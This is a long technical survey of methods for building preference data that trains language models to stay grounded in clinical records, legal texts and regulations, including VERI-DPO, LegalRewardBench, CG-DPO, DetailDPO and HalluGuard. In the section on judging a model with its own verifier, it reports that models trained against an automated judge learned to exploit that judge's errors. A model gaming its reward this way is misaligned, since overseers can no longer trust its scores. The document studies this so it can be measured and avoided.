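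ConFiQA's pairs don't teach a model when a passage deserves less trust. The passages are descriptions without an author, date or publisher, each contains a false fact that the question depends on, and the chosen answer always follows it. A model trained on them may learn to disregard clues such as the stray mention of Williams. Teaching it when to distrust a passage would require pairs in which the better answer sometimes departs from the passage and the input shows why. Changing the form of the chosen answer would also help. "The passage names Dan Romer, though I recall John Williams" reports the text accurately and warns the reader, but ConFiQA's scoring would count it as a failure.

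*When Context Misleads* (2026) builds training examples in which the input states whether its contents apply. In one, the model must count the letter "a" in a sentence after seeing several worked examples that each give one more than the true count. In one version, the worked examples are described as illustrating an alternative counting program that nobody has deployed, and the model must give the released program's result. The correct answer is then 6, although the worked examples point to 7. Like a statute marked as repealed, this input includes a warning not to rely on it, which a newspaper with a misprinted date would lack.

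## VERI-DPO: building pairs with an error-prone verifier in clinical summaries

A hospital's record is usually the best evidence of what happened to a patient, so a model that summarises a hospital stay should normally follow it. In *VERI-DPO*, Liu, Ni and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train a model to do this. They sampled pairs of summaries and used a small verifier to pick the better one in each pair. When the verifier labels a claim unsupported with high confidence, it is right only about 29% of the time, so much of the method is designed to get usable pairs from unreliable verdicts.

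### The task and the three labels

The model writes a Brief Hospital Course, the part of a discharge summary that describes the hospital stay for doctors who treat the patient later. The evidence is scattered across notes by nurses, doctors, radiologists and others. The median patient in the dataset has 25 notes, and one has 314.

Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, created the dataset from the records of 100 intensive-care patients in MIMIC-III, a research database with patients' identities removed. They took two summaries per patient, one by a clinician and one by a language model, and split them into 13,290 statements. Three clinicians compared each statement with the rest of the record and gave it one of three labels:

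- Supported: the record fully backs the statement.
- Not Supported: the record contradicts the statement or backs only part of it.
- Not Addressed: the record does not mention it.

For example, "Underwent coronary bypass surgery" is ungrounded and counts as Not Supported if the list of procedures doesn't include that operation. "Creatinine improved after fluids" is also ungrounded, but counts as Not Addressed, if the notes mention the fluids but give no trend for creatinine, a marker of kidney function.

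Twenty-five clinicians spent a total of 1,618 hours on the labelling. On short claims from the model-written summaries, they agreed 88.5% of the time. But when at least one of the three clinicians labelling a claim chose Not Supported, agreement fell to about a third. A majority vote settled most of these cases, and further physicians ruled on the rest.

Liu and colleagues used 72 of the patients for training, 8 for tuning and 20 for testing. They fine-tuned a model of about 8 billion parameters as the verifier on 9,217 labelled claims from the training patients. For each claim, a keyword search finds up to 50 extracts from the patient's record, and the verifier outputs a single letter representing the claim's label.

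### From 17,280 summaries to 1,513 pairs

The same 72 patients supplied the preference pairs:

1. A program builds 30 prompts for each patient, each with 18 extracts from the record in order of time.
2. The summarising model writes eight summaries for each prompt, or 17,280 in all.
3. The program splits each summary into sentences and treats up to 24 of them as claims.
4. The verifier labels each claim after a fresh search of the patient's record.
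5. A formula combines the labels into one score for the summary, called its utility, and the program looks for a suitable pair among the eight.

Let A, B and C be the numbers of claims that the verifier labels Supported, Not Supported and Not Addressed, and let n be their total. D is the number of repeated claims, and M is the number of remarks about the summary itself, which do not belong in a medical document. The utility is

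U = 1.0·A − 3.0·B − 0.5·C + 0.25·min(n, 12) − 2.0·D − 2.0·M

Liu and colleagues set the weights by checking the kinds of pairs those weights produced on the eight tuning patients. A Not Addressed claim carries a much smaller penalty than a Not Supported one because the search may have missed the evidence. As a result, the formula does little to discourage claims about things the record doesn't mention. In a summary with fewer than 12 claims, one more Not Addressed claim lowers the utility by only 0.25, since it also earns the coverage bonus, while one more Supported claim raises it by 1.25.

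The bonus and the credit for supported claims are meant to stop short, vague summaries from winning. Suppose two summaries describe an invented patient with pneumonia. The detailed one has 14 sentences on her antibiotics, scans and follow-up. Twelve are Supported, one reports a bypass operation that never happened, and one says her creatinine improved, which the notes do not mention. The vague one reads: "The patient was admitted with an infection. She received treatment. Her condition improved. She was discharged." The record supports all four sentences.

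| Term | Detailed summary | Vague summary |
|---|---|---|
| Supported claims | 12 × 1.0 = 12.0 | 4 × 1.0 = 4.0 |
| Not Supported claims | 1 × −3.0 = −3.0 | 0 |
| Not Addressed claims | 1 × −0.5 = −0.5 | 0 |
| Coverage bonus | 12 × 0.25 = 3.0 | 4 × 0.25 = 1.0 |
| Repetition and remarks | 0 | 0 |
| Utility | 11.5 | 5.0 |

The detailed summary scores 6.5 points higher despite its errors. If the program ranked summaries by the share of claims that are Not Supported, the vague one would rank higher, with 0% against 7%, and DPO would train the model to write vague summaries.

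A high utility is not enough to make a pair. The program keeps two summaries of the same extracts only if they meet four conditions:

1. Their utilities differ by at least 2.0.
2. Their numbers of claims differ by at most six.
3. The chosen summary has at most two Not Supported claims, and the verifier is confident about at most one of them.
4. The rejected summary has at least one confident Not Supported claim.

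A verdict counts as confident if the verifier's raw score for Not Supported exceeds its score for each of the other two labels by more than 0.8. This makes Not Supported at least 2.2 times as probable as either alternative.

The two summaries of the pneumonia patient would not form a pair, because their claim counts differ by ten and the vague one contains no confident Not Supported claim. A better partner for the detailed summary would have 13 claims, of which eight are Supported, four Not Supported (one of them confidently) and one Not Addressed. Its utility is −1.5, so the gap between the two is 13.0. Both summaries in this pair are detailed, so the model gains little by learning to write less.

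Of the 2,160 prompts, 1,513 (70%) produced a pair. The average utility gap was 20.3. The verifier labelled an average of 0.49 claims as Not Supported in chosen summaries and 4.66 in rejected ones.

### How unreliable verdicts can rank whole summaries

Only 8% of the clinician-labelled claims were Not Supported. The verifier's confident Not Supported verdicts, or flags, caught 18% of these, and 29% of the flags were correct. In 1,000 claims, 80 would be Not Supported, and the verifier would flag about 50 claims, 14 of them correctly. The 66 it missed would make up about 7% of the unflagged claims. A single flag is therefore weak evidence, although a flagged claim is about four times as likely to be Not Supported as an unflagged one.

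The evidence is stronger when one summary has many more flags than another. Suppose two summaries have 18 claims each, and the verifier flags five claims in one and none in the other. If the verifier's mistakes are independent, the flagged summary has 2.4 Not Supported claims on average, against 1.2 for the other. The flagged summary has more Not Supported claims about 64% of the time, the same number 19% of the time, and fewer 17% of the time. Excluding ties, about one pair in five would have its labels reversed.

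DPO can still learn from such data. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a version of the DPO loss that corrects for a known share of randomly reversed pairs. The correction fails only when half the pairs are reversed, because the labels then carry no information. The guide puts the usual error rate of human annotators at 5–20%, so the invented example is only slightly worse than many human datasets.

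The verifier's errors are probably not independent. Comparing whole summaries averages out random errors but not consistent ones. For example, if the search misses the surgeon's notes, the verifier may flag every true sentence about an operation, and the resulting pairs would train the model to say less about surgery.

Some of the flags counted as wrong may also be defensible, because clinicians often disagree about this label. At least one other verifier has the same weakness. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) had two people check 300 verdicts by an automatic system that compares claims with web search results. Where the two people agreed, the system was right on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected.

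Selecting pairs can matter more than correcting their labels. *When Good Verifiers Go Bad* (2026) trained a model that answers questions about images, using pairs ranked by a verifier. DPO without selection lowered accuracy on test questions to 50.5%. DPO on a selected subset reached 54.0%, and correcting the verifier's rankings in that subset added only 0.8 points.

### Results on the 20 test patients

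The test used 120 prompts from the 20 held-out patients. Two judges scored the results: the verifier that had chosen the training pairs, and GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model not used for mining or training. In the table, SFT means fine-tuning on only the chosen summaries, and best-of-8 means the verifier picked one of eight summaries from the original model.

| Method | Not Supported, verifier | Not Supported, GPT-4o | Supported claims per summary, verifier | Supported claims per summary, GPT-4o | Length in characters |
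|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.7% | 11.6% | 15.0 | 12.0 | 1,855 |
| SFT | 10.1% | 10.0% | 14.4 | 12.8 | 1,865 |
| Best-of-8 | 3.4% | 8.3% | 18.9 | 14.4 | 1,900 |
| VERI-DPO | 1.9% | 6.4% | 19.1 | 14.6 | 2,159 |

VERI-DPO cut the rate of Not Supported claims by 82% according to the verifier and by 45% according to GPT-4o. Its summaries were also longer and had more supported claims under both judges, so the reduction did not come from saying less. SFT on the same chosen summaries achieved little, which means most of the benefit came from comparing them with the rejected summaries.

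VERI-DPO also beat best-of-8 under both judges, although it generates only one summary per prompt. But in WebGPT, choosing the best of many answers worked better than training on the same reward.

A blinded comparison of 50 pairs of summaries also favoured VERI-DPO. Two researchers who specialise in generating and summarising medical text saw the evidence with one summary from before training and one from VERI-DPO. Across their 100 assessments, they judged the VERI-DPO summary more faithful 56 times and the original 18 times, with a tie or no preference in the other 26. They judged that the VERI-DPO summary better preserved medically important information 47 times and that the original did 20 times. The two researchers agreed on 58–64% of pairs, depending on the question.

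### A smaller gain on 1,000 new patients

Liu and colleagues then ran the same models, without further training, on 1,000 patients from MIMIC-IV, a later version of the database. They fixed the choice of patients, the settings and the analysis before looking at any results.

| Measure | Before training | VERI-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Not Supported, verifier | 1.94% | 0.93% |
| Not Supported, GPT-4o | 11.17% | 10.22% |
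| Not Addressed, GPT-4o | 7.16% | 4.82% |
| Claims per summary | 10.04 | 10.03 |

When GPT-4o labelled the claims, the Not Supported rate fell by less than one percentage point, or about 9% of its starting value. With 1,000 patients, this drop is unlikely to be due to chance (95% confidence interval 0.63 to 1.28 points), but it is far smaller than the 5.2-point drop on the first test set. The rate of Not Addressed claims, which the record did not address, fell by 2.3 points. After training, 67.6% of summaries still contained at least one claim labelled Not Supported or Not Addressed, down from 75.9%.

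These summaries were about half as long as those in the first test, and the verifier found little wrong with them even before training, which left little room for measurable improvement. This does not explain GPT-4o's result, because GPT-4o started from nearly the same rate in both tests. Both databases come from the same hospital, so the test does not show how well the model would work elsewhere.

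### Random pairs and missing coverage controls

To find out which parts of the method mattered, the researchers built three other sets of pairs from the same 1,513 prompts. They trained three models on each set and three more on a rebuilt version of the full method. The table gives the averages.

| Pairs | Not Supported, verifier | Not Supported, GPT-4o | Supported claims, GPT-4o | Duplication score |
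|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 1.34% | 7.39% | 13.1 | 0.018 |
| Random pairs | 10.33% | 10.16% | 11.6 | 0.084 |
| No coverage controls | 1.56% | 8.56% | 12.4 | 0.090 |
| No limits on confident verdicts | 1.97% | 7.05% | 13.9 | 0.008 |

For the random pairs, a program picked two summaries of the same extracts and randomly labelled one "chosen". Training on them barely improved the verifier's score, so DPO by itself does not produce the gain.

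Removing the coverage controls took away the bonus, the penalties for repetition and remarks, and the limit on the difference in length, so the program ranked summaries by (A − 3B − 0.5C) / n. The vague summary of the pneumonia patient then scores 1.0 and the detailed one 0.61. If the verifier was confident about the bypass error, the program would now keep the pair, with the vague summary as the chosen one. The real pairs shifted the same way. Chosen summaries had 1.6 fewer claims than rejected ones, although the gap in Not Supported claims was wider than in the full method. The trained models' summaries were more repetitive, and GPT-4o found fewer supported claims and more unsupported ones in them. The verifier's score hardly changed, so someone relying on it alone would have missed most of the damage.

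Dropping the limits on confident verdicts did no clear harm. The Not Supported rate under GPT-4o was slightly lower, though the difference was not significant, and the summaries contained more supported claims. The flag that is right 29% of the time may therefore be unnecessary, provided the utility formula counts all the verdicts. This evidence is limited because 82% of the pairs were the same as in the full method.

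GPT-4o gave the model in the main test a Not Supported rate of 6.4%, but the researchers had selected that model on the tuning patients. The three models retrained with the full method averaged 7.4%, which is a better guide to what another run would achieve.

The coverage controls count claims regardless of their importance, so they can miss the loss of important content. In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with reinforcement learning and measured coverage with a checklist of points that each answer should include. A reward for grounding alone raised the share of fully grounded answers from 21% to 41%, but coverage fell from 0.459 to 0.334 and the average number of claims from 16.0 to 11.7. When the reward also favoured more supported sentences and generally better answers, the average number of claims rose to 19.9, but coverage was 0.418, still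 below its starting point. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), a reward for accuracy and detail likewise led a model to add true but less relevant statements.

VERI-DPO's utility formula has the same weakness, and a model could also raise its count of supported claims by copying sentences from the record. The researchers' 47–20 judgement on important information is the best evidence that this did not harm the summaries.

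### Judging a model with the verifier that trained it

The verifier that selected the training pairs also measured the fall from 10.7% to 1.9%. A model trained on a verifier's choices learns to write sentences that the verifier accepts, whether or not the record supports them, so the improvement in score is partly circular.

Selection alone can also make the verifier overstate the improvement, even when the model has learned nothing about the verifier's errors. Best-of-8, which involves no training, cut the Not Supported rate by 68% according to the verifier but by only 28% according to GPT-4o. The summary with the fewest flags out of eight will often be one whose errors the verifier happened to miss, and a second judge finds some of them.

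GPT-4o's smaller figure is not simply the true one. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows how a judge's mistakes distort the rates it reports. If a judge catches a share s of the unsupported claims and wrongly flags a share f of the others, then

reported rate = f + (s − f) · true rate

If s and f are the same for both models, the reported difference is the true difference multiplied by s − f, so an imperfect judge makes a real improvement look smaller. The two judges' starting rates are also not comparable, because GPT-4o compared each claim with the extracts in the prompt, while the verifier searched the patient's wider record.

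The assumption of equal error rates is hardest to defend for the verifier, because one of the two models was trained on its preferences. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against applying one correction to two models without justification, since a judge may err at different rates on each.

How badly this can go wrong depends on the judge. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models trained with reinforcement learning eventually earned almost the highest possible reward from the judge used in training. When that judge gave its verdict without reasoning first, a stronger independent judge found that the models had severely exploited its errors. When the training judge reasoned first, the independent judge's scores rose too. VERI-DPO's verifier gives a single letter without reasoning, but the model trains on a fixed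 set of pairs, so it has less opportunity to learn to exploit the verifier's errors.

Using separate judges for training and evaluation is a partial remedy. *MedAD-R1* (2026), a medical image model, was trained with rewards from one model and evaluated by three others from different families. A wider comparison by Amatya and colleagues shows why such a check is needed. They trained the same base model with five published methods for making models more factual, and scored the results with common judges. No method fully reproduced its published results, and almost none of the differences from the base model on the common tests were significant improvements. Smaller training budgets than in the original work may explain some of this. VERI-DPO has stronger support than those methods did, since GPT-4o and two human readers confirmed the direction of its result.

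### Twenty patients and no practising clinicians

The 120 test prompts include six from each of 20 patients, so they are not independent, and Liu and colleagues averaged each patient's results before running statistical tests. The Not Supported rate, as judged by GPT-4o, fell by 5.8 points (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 8.0). Eighteen of the 20 patients improved under each judge. The direction of the effect is fairly secure for patients like these, but its size is not, as the transfer test confirmed. Liu and colleagues chose the weights and thresholds using a tuning set of only eight patients.

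The two human judges were researchers and might have missed errors that a doctor would catch. *Artificial Authority*, a review of automated judges in healthcare, describes a study in which a model's scores for summaries of patient records agreed closely with clinicians' scores (intraclass correlation 0.818). The model took 22 seconds per summary, while the clinicians took about ten minutes. But the scores covered nine aspects of quality, including organisation, so the agreement does not show that a model can replace clinicians in checking individual claims.

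Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, did use clinicians to evaluate summaries. In their method, a detector marks suspect passages in a summary and the model revises them. The revised summary becomes the chosen answer and the original the rejected one. Two clinicians independently marked the errors without knowing which system had written each summary, and the team resolved their disagreements. Llama-3.1-8B made 29 errors before training and 15 after DPO with the better of two detectors.

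SFT on clinician-written summaries raised the count to 57. Clinicians often know things about a patient that are missing from the supplied notes, so imitating their summaries may teach a model to add details it cannot support. DPO mainly removed unsupported details such as conditions and procedures. The summaries contained eight claims that directly contradicted the notes both before and after training.

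## Preference data for legal and regulatory answers

The labels behind VERI-DPO took 25 clinicians 1,618 hours. Lawyers and regulators have published expert writing that could replace some of this kind of labelling, including exam questions with answers, court handbooks and decisions full of citations. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) turned 100 existing questions about criminal law into 1,220 preference pairs, which they call LegalRewardBench. Two other projects from the same year made rejected answers by altering details in court citations and safety regulations.

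### From 100 questions to 1,220 pairs

The questions come from *Legal RAG Bench* (Butler and Butler, 2026), a test for legal search and answering systems. Butler and Butler divided the Criminal Charge Book, a reference work from the Judicial College of Victoria in Australia, into 4,876 passages. They picked passages at random and had legal experts write a question for each that, as far as possible, only that passage could answer, along with a full reference answer. The experts avoided the passage's own wording in the questions, so a keyword search often misses the passage.

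For each question in LegalRewardBench, a program assembles six sets of ten passages. Three sets contain the key passage and nine distractors, and three contain only distractors. The program picks distractors at random, by keyword search, or by semantic search, which looks for similar meaning. It never takes them from the same part of the book as the key passage, because a neighbouring section might also contain the answer.

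Four open models of 14 to 744 billion parameters answered every question under all six conditions, producing 2,400 answers. Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, labelled them. The four answers to each question under each condition form six pairs, making 3,600 comparisons in all. Only 1,220 of these (34%) had a winner, and the researchers discarded the ties.

When the key passage was missing, the models refused correctly 95% of the time with random distractors, but only 74% of the time with distractors chosen by either search method. As in Trust-Align, the useful unanswerable cases are those with passages on the right topic.

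### Which answer wins

An answer can be better than another in one respect and worse in another, so the researchers needed an order of priorities. They adapted one from ContextualJudgeBench, a set of 2,000 pairs that Xu, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Does Context Matter?*, built to test models that judge answers against supplied evidence. When the key passage is present, LegalRewardBench applies these rules in turn and stops at the first difference:

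1. An attempt to answer beats a refusal.
2. The answer that the passages support better wins.
3. An answer with the correct legal conclusion beats one with the wrong conclusion.
4. An answer that includes the essential conditions and exceptions beats one that omits them.

When the key passage is missing, a refusal beats any attempt, and nothing else counts.

One question is whether a judge must excuse a juror who knows the accused. Under the key passage, the court may excuse a person who cannot consider the case impartially. The answer "No, the court may do so but is not required to" is preferred to a refusal if this passage is supplied, and the refusal is preferred if it is not. Without the passage, the answer is still right in law, but the reader has nothing to check it against, and rewarding it would teach the model to answer from memory.

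Most pairs turn on refusal, as the table shows. Lengths are average numbers of tokens.

| What decided the pair | Pairs | Length of chosen answer | Length of rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt beats refusal (key passage present) | 610 | 93.9 | 10.6 |
| Refusal beats attempt (key passage missing) | 347 | 11.9 | 104.3 |
| Support (169), correctness (56) or completeness (38) | 263 | 76.6 | 78.4 |

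A question may still be answerable after its key passage is removed. When Butler and Butler tested a search system from OpenAI, it found the key passage for 52% of the questions, yet two language models answered 76–77% correctly from its results. Some of those answers may have come from the models' memory, but Butler and Butler accept that other passages can also be relevant. LegalRewardBench excludes the surrounding part of the book, which removes many such passages but perhaps not a rule restated in another chapter.

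### Training a model to judge answers

LegalRewardBench trains reward models, which score answers that other models have written. Franzone and colleagues train them with DPO and use the probability that the trained model gives to an answer as that answer's score. They count a pair as correct if the chosen answer scores higher than the rejected one. They did not test whether the trained models write better answers.

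Judging answers against supplied evidence is hard even for large models. Xu and colleagues showed each pair of answers twice, once in each order, and required the right choice both times, so guessing would score 25%. The best of their 20 models, OpenAI's o1 from 2024, scored 55.3%. It recognised unnecessary refusals 96.0% of the time but necessary ones only 48.4% of the time. Judges tend to prefer a substantive answer, even if the evidence does not support it.

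Scoring by probability brings a different bias. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so it usually falls as the answer gets longer. Suppose a model gives every token a log-probability of −0.5. A refusal of 11 tokens scores −5.5 and an answer of 94 tokens scores −47, so the refusal wins whatever the passages contain. For the legal test, Franzone and colleagues therefore divide by T, the number of tokens:

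score = log π(y | x) / T

Both answers in the example now score −0.5. This corrects the scoring but leaves the bias in the training pairs, where length almost perfectly predicts which answer is the refusal. A model can learn when to prefer one short stock sentence without learning to recognise a refusal that is worded differently.

### Correcting the length of the answers

To remove this clue, the researchers had Ministral-8B, one of the models they later trained, rewrite the shorter answer in each uneven pair. The model expanded chosen refusals to two or three sentences explaining what was missing. For rejected refusals, it was told to ignore the passages and write a replacement answer of similar length from general knowledge.

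The second kind of rewriting changes what the model learns from the pair. The original taught it not to refuse when the evidence is sufficient, while the new version teaches it to prefer a supported answer to an invented one. If the program rewrote all 610 of these pairs, no refusal in the legal data remained as a rejected answer. The invented answer could also happen to be right and agree with the passage, which would leave little basis for rejecting it. ContextualJudgeBench has a better solution. Its rejected answers are still unnecessary refusals, but they average 95 tokens against 108 for the preferred answers, so length is only a weak clue to which answer is better.

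The table gives the percentage of correct choices on 280 legal validation and test pairs. "General pairs" are the 1,600 training pairs from ContextualJudgeBench.

| Training data | Gemma 2 2B | Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.8 | 59.3 |
| General pairs | 66.4 | 67.6 |
| Original legal pairs | 63.6 | 61.9 |
| General and original legal pairs | 65.7 | 66.0 |
| Length-corrected legal pairs | 81.1 | 81.8 |
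| General and length-corrected legal pairs | 81.4 | 84.9 |

The original legal pairs helped less than general pairs, and adding them to the general pairs brought no benefit. Length correction made a large difference, but the researchers had rewritten the test pairs in the same way, using Ministral-8B to invent answers and expand refusals. Only the models trained on corrected pairs had such text in their training data.

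On the 156 test pairs alone, Ministral-8B rose from 56.4% to 91.7% after DPO on the general and corrected legal pairs. SFT on the chosen answers from the same data reached only 58.3%. On the general test, the model scored 56.8% before training, 60.3% after SFT and 72.7% after DPO. These comparisons favour DPO because the test measures the same gap in probability that DPO widens, so they do not show which method would make the model write better.

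The 91.7% also looks less reliable beside the combined result of 84.9%. Together, the two figures imply about 77% on the 124 validation pairs, up from about 63% before training. The paper lists computing costs for rewriting the training and test pairs but not the validation pairs. If the validation pairs kept their original wording, the gain on ordinary model answers was about 14 points, compared with 35 on rewritten ones. Chance could also explain much of the difference, because the researchers split the data by question and each set contains only about ten questions. Of the 156 test pairs, 138 began as comparisons between an attempt and a refusal, so few compare two of the original models' answers.

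### Agreement among four judge models

To check the labels from GPT-OSS-120B, Franzone and colleagues had three other models label all 2,400 answers. When they rebuilt the pairs from these independent labels, 91.7% kept the same chosen and rejected answers (the test accuracy is the same figure by coincidence), and only 1.2% swapped them.

This agreement comes mostly from the easiest judgement, whether a response was an attempt or a refusal, on which the four judges agreed 99.9% of the time. They agreed 84.3% of the time on whether the passages supported an answer, but agreement beyond chance (Fleiss' kappa) was only 0.38. Kappa is low partly because 86% of the answers were labelled "fully supported", which makes agreement by chance more likely.

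The pairs show the same contrast. Of the 957 pairs that depend on refusal, 99.8% kept their direction, which implies that only about 164 of the other 263 (62%) did. The judges were therefore much less reliable on pairs that compare how well two answers use the evidence. No lawyer checked the labels, and the four judges are language models, which can all make the same mistake.

### Transfer to US law

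The researchers also tested the trained models on two sets of US legal questions from *A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark* (Zheng, Guha and colleagues, 2025). Housing Statute QA contains yes-or-no questions about state housing law, and Bar Exam QA contains multiple-choice questions from the exam for new lawyers. Each question came with a passage supporting the correct answer.

Training raised Ministral-8B's score on 500 housing questions from 54.2% to 70.4%. Before training, the model answered "Yes" almost every time, so it got 100% of the "Yes" questions right but only 0.3% of the "No" questions. After training, it got 60.7% of the "Yes" questions and 74.2% of the "No" questions right. Much of the gain came from no longer answering "Yes" by default, but the model must also have started to use the questions or statutes, since random answers would score about 50% on each type.

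Other results were weaker. Ministral-8B gained 4.3 points on 117 bar exam questions, which is within the margin of error, and two larger Qwen models gained between 0 and 2.6 points across both tests. Franzone and colleagues describe the training data as mainly Victorian criminal law, but 1,600 of the 2,540 training pairs were general. There was no US test of a model trained only on the general pairs, so it is unknown how much the legal data contributed.

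### CG-DPO: altered court citations

Court decisions offer another source of correct examples. Ovcharov (2026), in *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle*, took statute citations from Ukraine's national register of court decisions and altered them to make rejected answers. The method, Citation Grounding DPO (CG-DPO), needs no annotators. A program writes the chosen and rejected answers from the same fixed template, with only the citation changed, in one of these ways:

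- It cites a different article of the same code. Article 625 of the Civil Code becomes Article 130, for example.
- It cites another code, sometimes with the same article number.
- It invents an article number between 9000 and 9999, where no Ukrainian code has any articles.

The program made one pair for each of 2,244 decisions from 2024. After DPO on 1,795 of these pairs, the small open model Qwen2.5-3B preferred the correct citation in 99.7% of validation pairs, averaged over three runs. It had passed 95% after 30 of the 339 training updates.

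Ovcharov warns that this accuracy overstates what the model learned. In about a quarter of the pairs, the invented article number alone reveals the answer. In another half, the name of the code does not fit the surrounding text. The model can solve both kinds without knowing which provision governs the dispute. APO's pair about the Vikings was harder because both opponents appeared in the passages. Ovcharov suggests building the wrong answers from neighbouring articles in the same chapter, or from provisions no longer in force on the relevant date, and also testing what the model writes.

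A register of citations also has limits as a source of labels. In the same paper, Ovcharov checked 400 answers from four commercial models against two versions of the register's citation data. The share of citations that looked false was 15–21% with the smaller version and 0.1–1.1% with the larger one. He looked up 54 citations that had looked false with the smaller version, and all of them named real provisions. Even a complete register would show only that an article exists and that courts cite it, while grounding depends on whether the article supports the particular claim.

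### DetailDPO: small changes and exact quotations

*Reducing Detail Hallucinations in Long-Context Regulatory Understanding via Targeted Preference Optimization*, by Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026), deals with answers that get a rule almost right. Its method, DetailDPO, creates each rejected answer by changing one detail of a correct one. The detail can be a limit (70 megapascals becomes 75), a unit (megapascals become bars), the scope of a rule, its force ("shall" becomes "should") or a condition attached to it.

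These small changes focus the training on the altered words. Everything before the altered detail is identical in both answers, so its probability cancels out of the DPO loss. The later text is also the same, but its probability can differ slightly because it follows a different detail. Measured on 500 training examples, the gradient at the altered words was 3.8 times as large as elsewhere, compared with 1.1 times for ordinary pairs.

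DetailDPO also trains the model to quote its source. Suppose the correct answer has m quotations. Let qⱼ be the wording of quotation j, and dⱼ and sⱼ the document and section it comes from. The loss is

total loss = DPO loss − 0.5 · (1/m) · ( log π(q₁ | x, d₁, s₁) + … + log π(qₘ | x, dₘ, sₘ) )

If there is one quotation and the model gives it a probability of 0.14, the added term is 0.5 × 1.97 = 0.98. Raising the probability to 0.5 cuts the term to 0.35. Like an SFT term, it penalises any fall in the probability of the correct wording, but it applies only to the quotation, not the rest of the chosen answer.

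The data come from 172 Chinese, US and European regulatory documents and 150 synthetic ones. The team could not obtain the full text of some Chinese standards, so it reconstructed them from public information about their clauses. Three experts marked the correct details and supporting quotations, while a program annotated the synthetic documents. Another program altered the details to make 13,000 pairs, of which 10,000 were for training.

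The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B on documents kept out of training. The error rate is the share of details the model got wrong, and citation F1 measures how well its citations matched the experts'.

| Method | Detail error rate | Citation F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28% | 40 |
| SFT | 19% | 56 |
| DPO with ordinary rejected answers | 15% | 64 |
| DetailDPO without the quotation term | 12% | 66 |
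| DetailDPO | 11% | 73 |

Most of the reduction in error rate relative to ordinary DPO comes from the one-detail pairs, while the quotation term mainly improves the citations. Unlike the tests of LegalRewardBench and CG-DPO, this test scores answers that the model wrote. In one example, a hydrogen store operates at 75 megapascals and the standard allows 70. The untrained model gave the 75 from the question as the legal limit, while the trained model found the right figure. The planted errors in the training data changed limits by 10–20%, so the trained model avoided a mistake somewhat different from those it had seen. Long inputs remained difficult, and the trained model still got 15% of the details wrong when given 32,000 to 64,000 tokens of regulations.

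### What reused expert work saves

Finding the passage that settles a legal question is slow. Zheng and colleagues needed about six months to annotate Bar Exam QA, with a law student searching for a passage to support each past exam question. They saved much of this work on Housing Statute QA by adapting a database in which legal researchers had already answered questions about eviction and cited the relevant statutes. LegalRewardBench also saves work by getting an average of 12 preference pairs from each question, and DetailDPO gets up to five from each annotated example.

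The extra pairs still cover only LegalRewardBench's 100 questions about one state's criminal law. The experts judged their own reference answers, not the new ones, so a person or model still has to check whether the passages support each new claim. The four judge models were least consistent on this check.

Mistakes in the original material also spread. Humanity's Last Exam, a test that experts wrote at a cost of at least $500,000, includes a question about who owns two plots of land. Butler and Butler found that the question does not name a jurisdiction and that its answer is almost certainly wrong. In LegalRewardBench, a wrong reference answer would distort the labels for correctness and completeness, and a wrongly chosen key passage would affect all six conditions.

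Legal material also goes out of date. Housing Statute QA mostly uses statutes from 2021. Old statutes can still be used to train a model to follow a text. To train it to notice that a statute has been repealed, the preference pairs would have to include the date of the question and the period when the statute was in force.

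## HalluGuard: training a small verifier with ORPO

Building preference pairs automatically can take hundreds of thousands of checks on whether evidence supports a claim. VERI-DPO's 17,280 summaries, with up to 24 claims each, needed up to 414,720 checks. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that 1,200 such checks cost $15.30 with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and about $0.10 with its own 8-billion-parameter verifier on rented hardware. At those rates, 414,720 checks would cost roughly $5,300 with GPT-5.2 or $35 with the *FaithLens* verifier.

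Savings on this scale date back to at least *MiniCheck* (2024), whose 770-million-parameter verifier matched GPT-4's accuracy at 1/400 of the cost. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), using cheaper verifiers during training cut the cost of grading answers to health questions by 98.8–99.7%, mostly through lower prices per token.

Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues (2025) trained HalluGuard, a verifier with 4 billion parameters, small enough for a bank or other regulated company to run on its own machines. Given a document and a claim, HalluGuard writes out its reasoning, labels the claim "grounded" or "hallucinated", and justifies the label from the document. Here preference optimisation trains the verifier itself, so each preference pair consists of two verdicts on the same claim.

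### From 250,000 web pages to 75,360 pairs

The documents come from FineWeb, a large public collection of web pages. The pipeline starts with a random sample of 250,000 English pages and runs as follows:

1. A program removes pages with unsafe terms, fewer than five sentences, fewer than 50 words, boilerplate such as cookie notices, or passages that repeat an earlier page. This leaves 86,024 documents (34%).
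2. Llama 3.3 70B rewrites each document in one of 18 styles, such as a formal report, an interview or the summary of a meeting. The aim is to prepare the verifier for documents that do not read like web pages.
3. The same model writes one claim per document. Half of the claims follow from the document, a quarter contradict it, and a quarter add information that it does not contain.
4. Two models from the Qwen3 family, with 32 billion and 0.6 billion parameters, each judge the claim and justify their verdict. The larger model's response becomes the chosen one and the smaller model's the rejected one.
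5. A program discards the pair if the larger model's label differs from the label the claim was written to have. This leaves 83,020 pairs.
6. Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large 2 compare the two responses without knowing which is which. The pair survives only if both prefer the larger model's response, which leaves 75,360.

The yield is 30% of the original pages, or 88% of the generated claims, so most of the loss comes from cleaning web text before a model generates any text.

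One preference pair concerns the claim that St. Blasius Church is over 850 years old and dates from the reign of King Stephen. The chosen response correctly labels the claim grounded, while the rejected response labels it hallucinated and then quotes the sentence that supports the claim.

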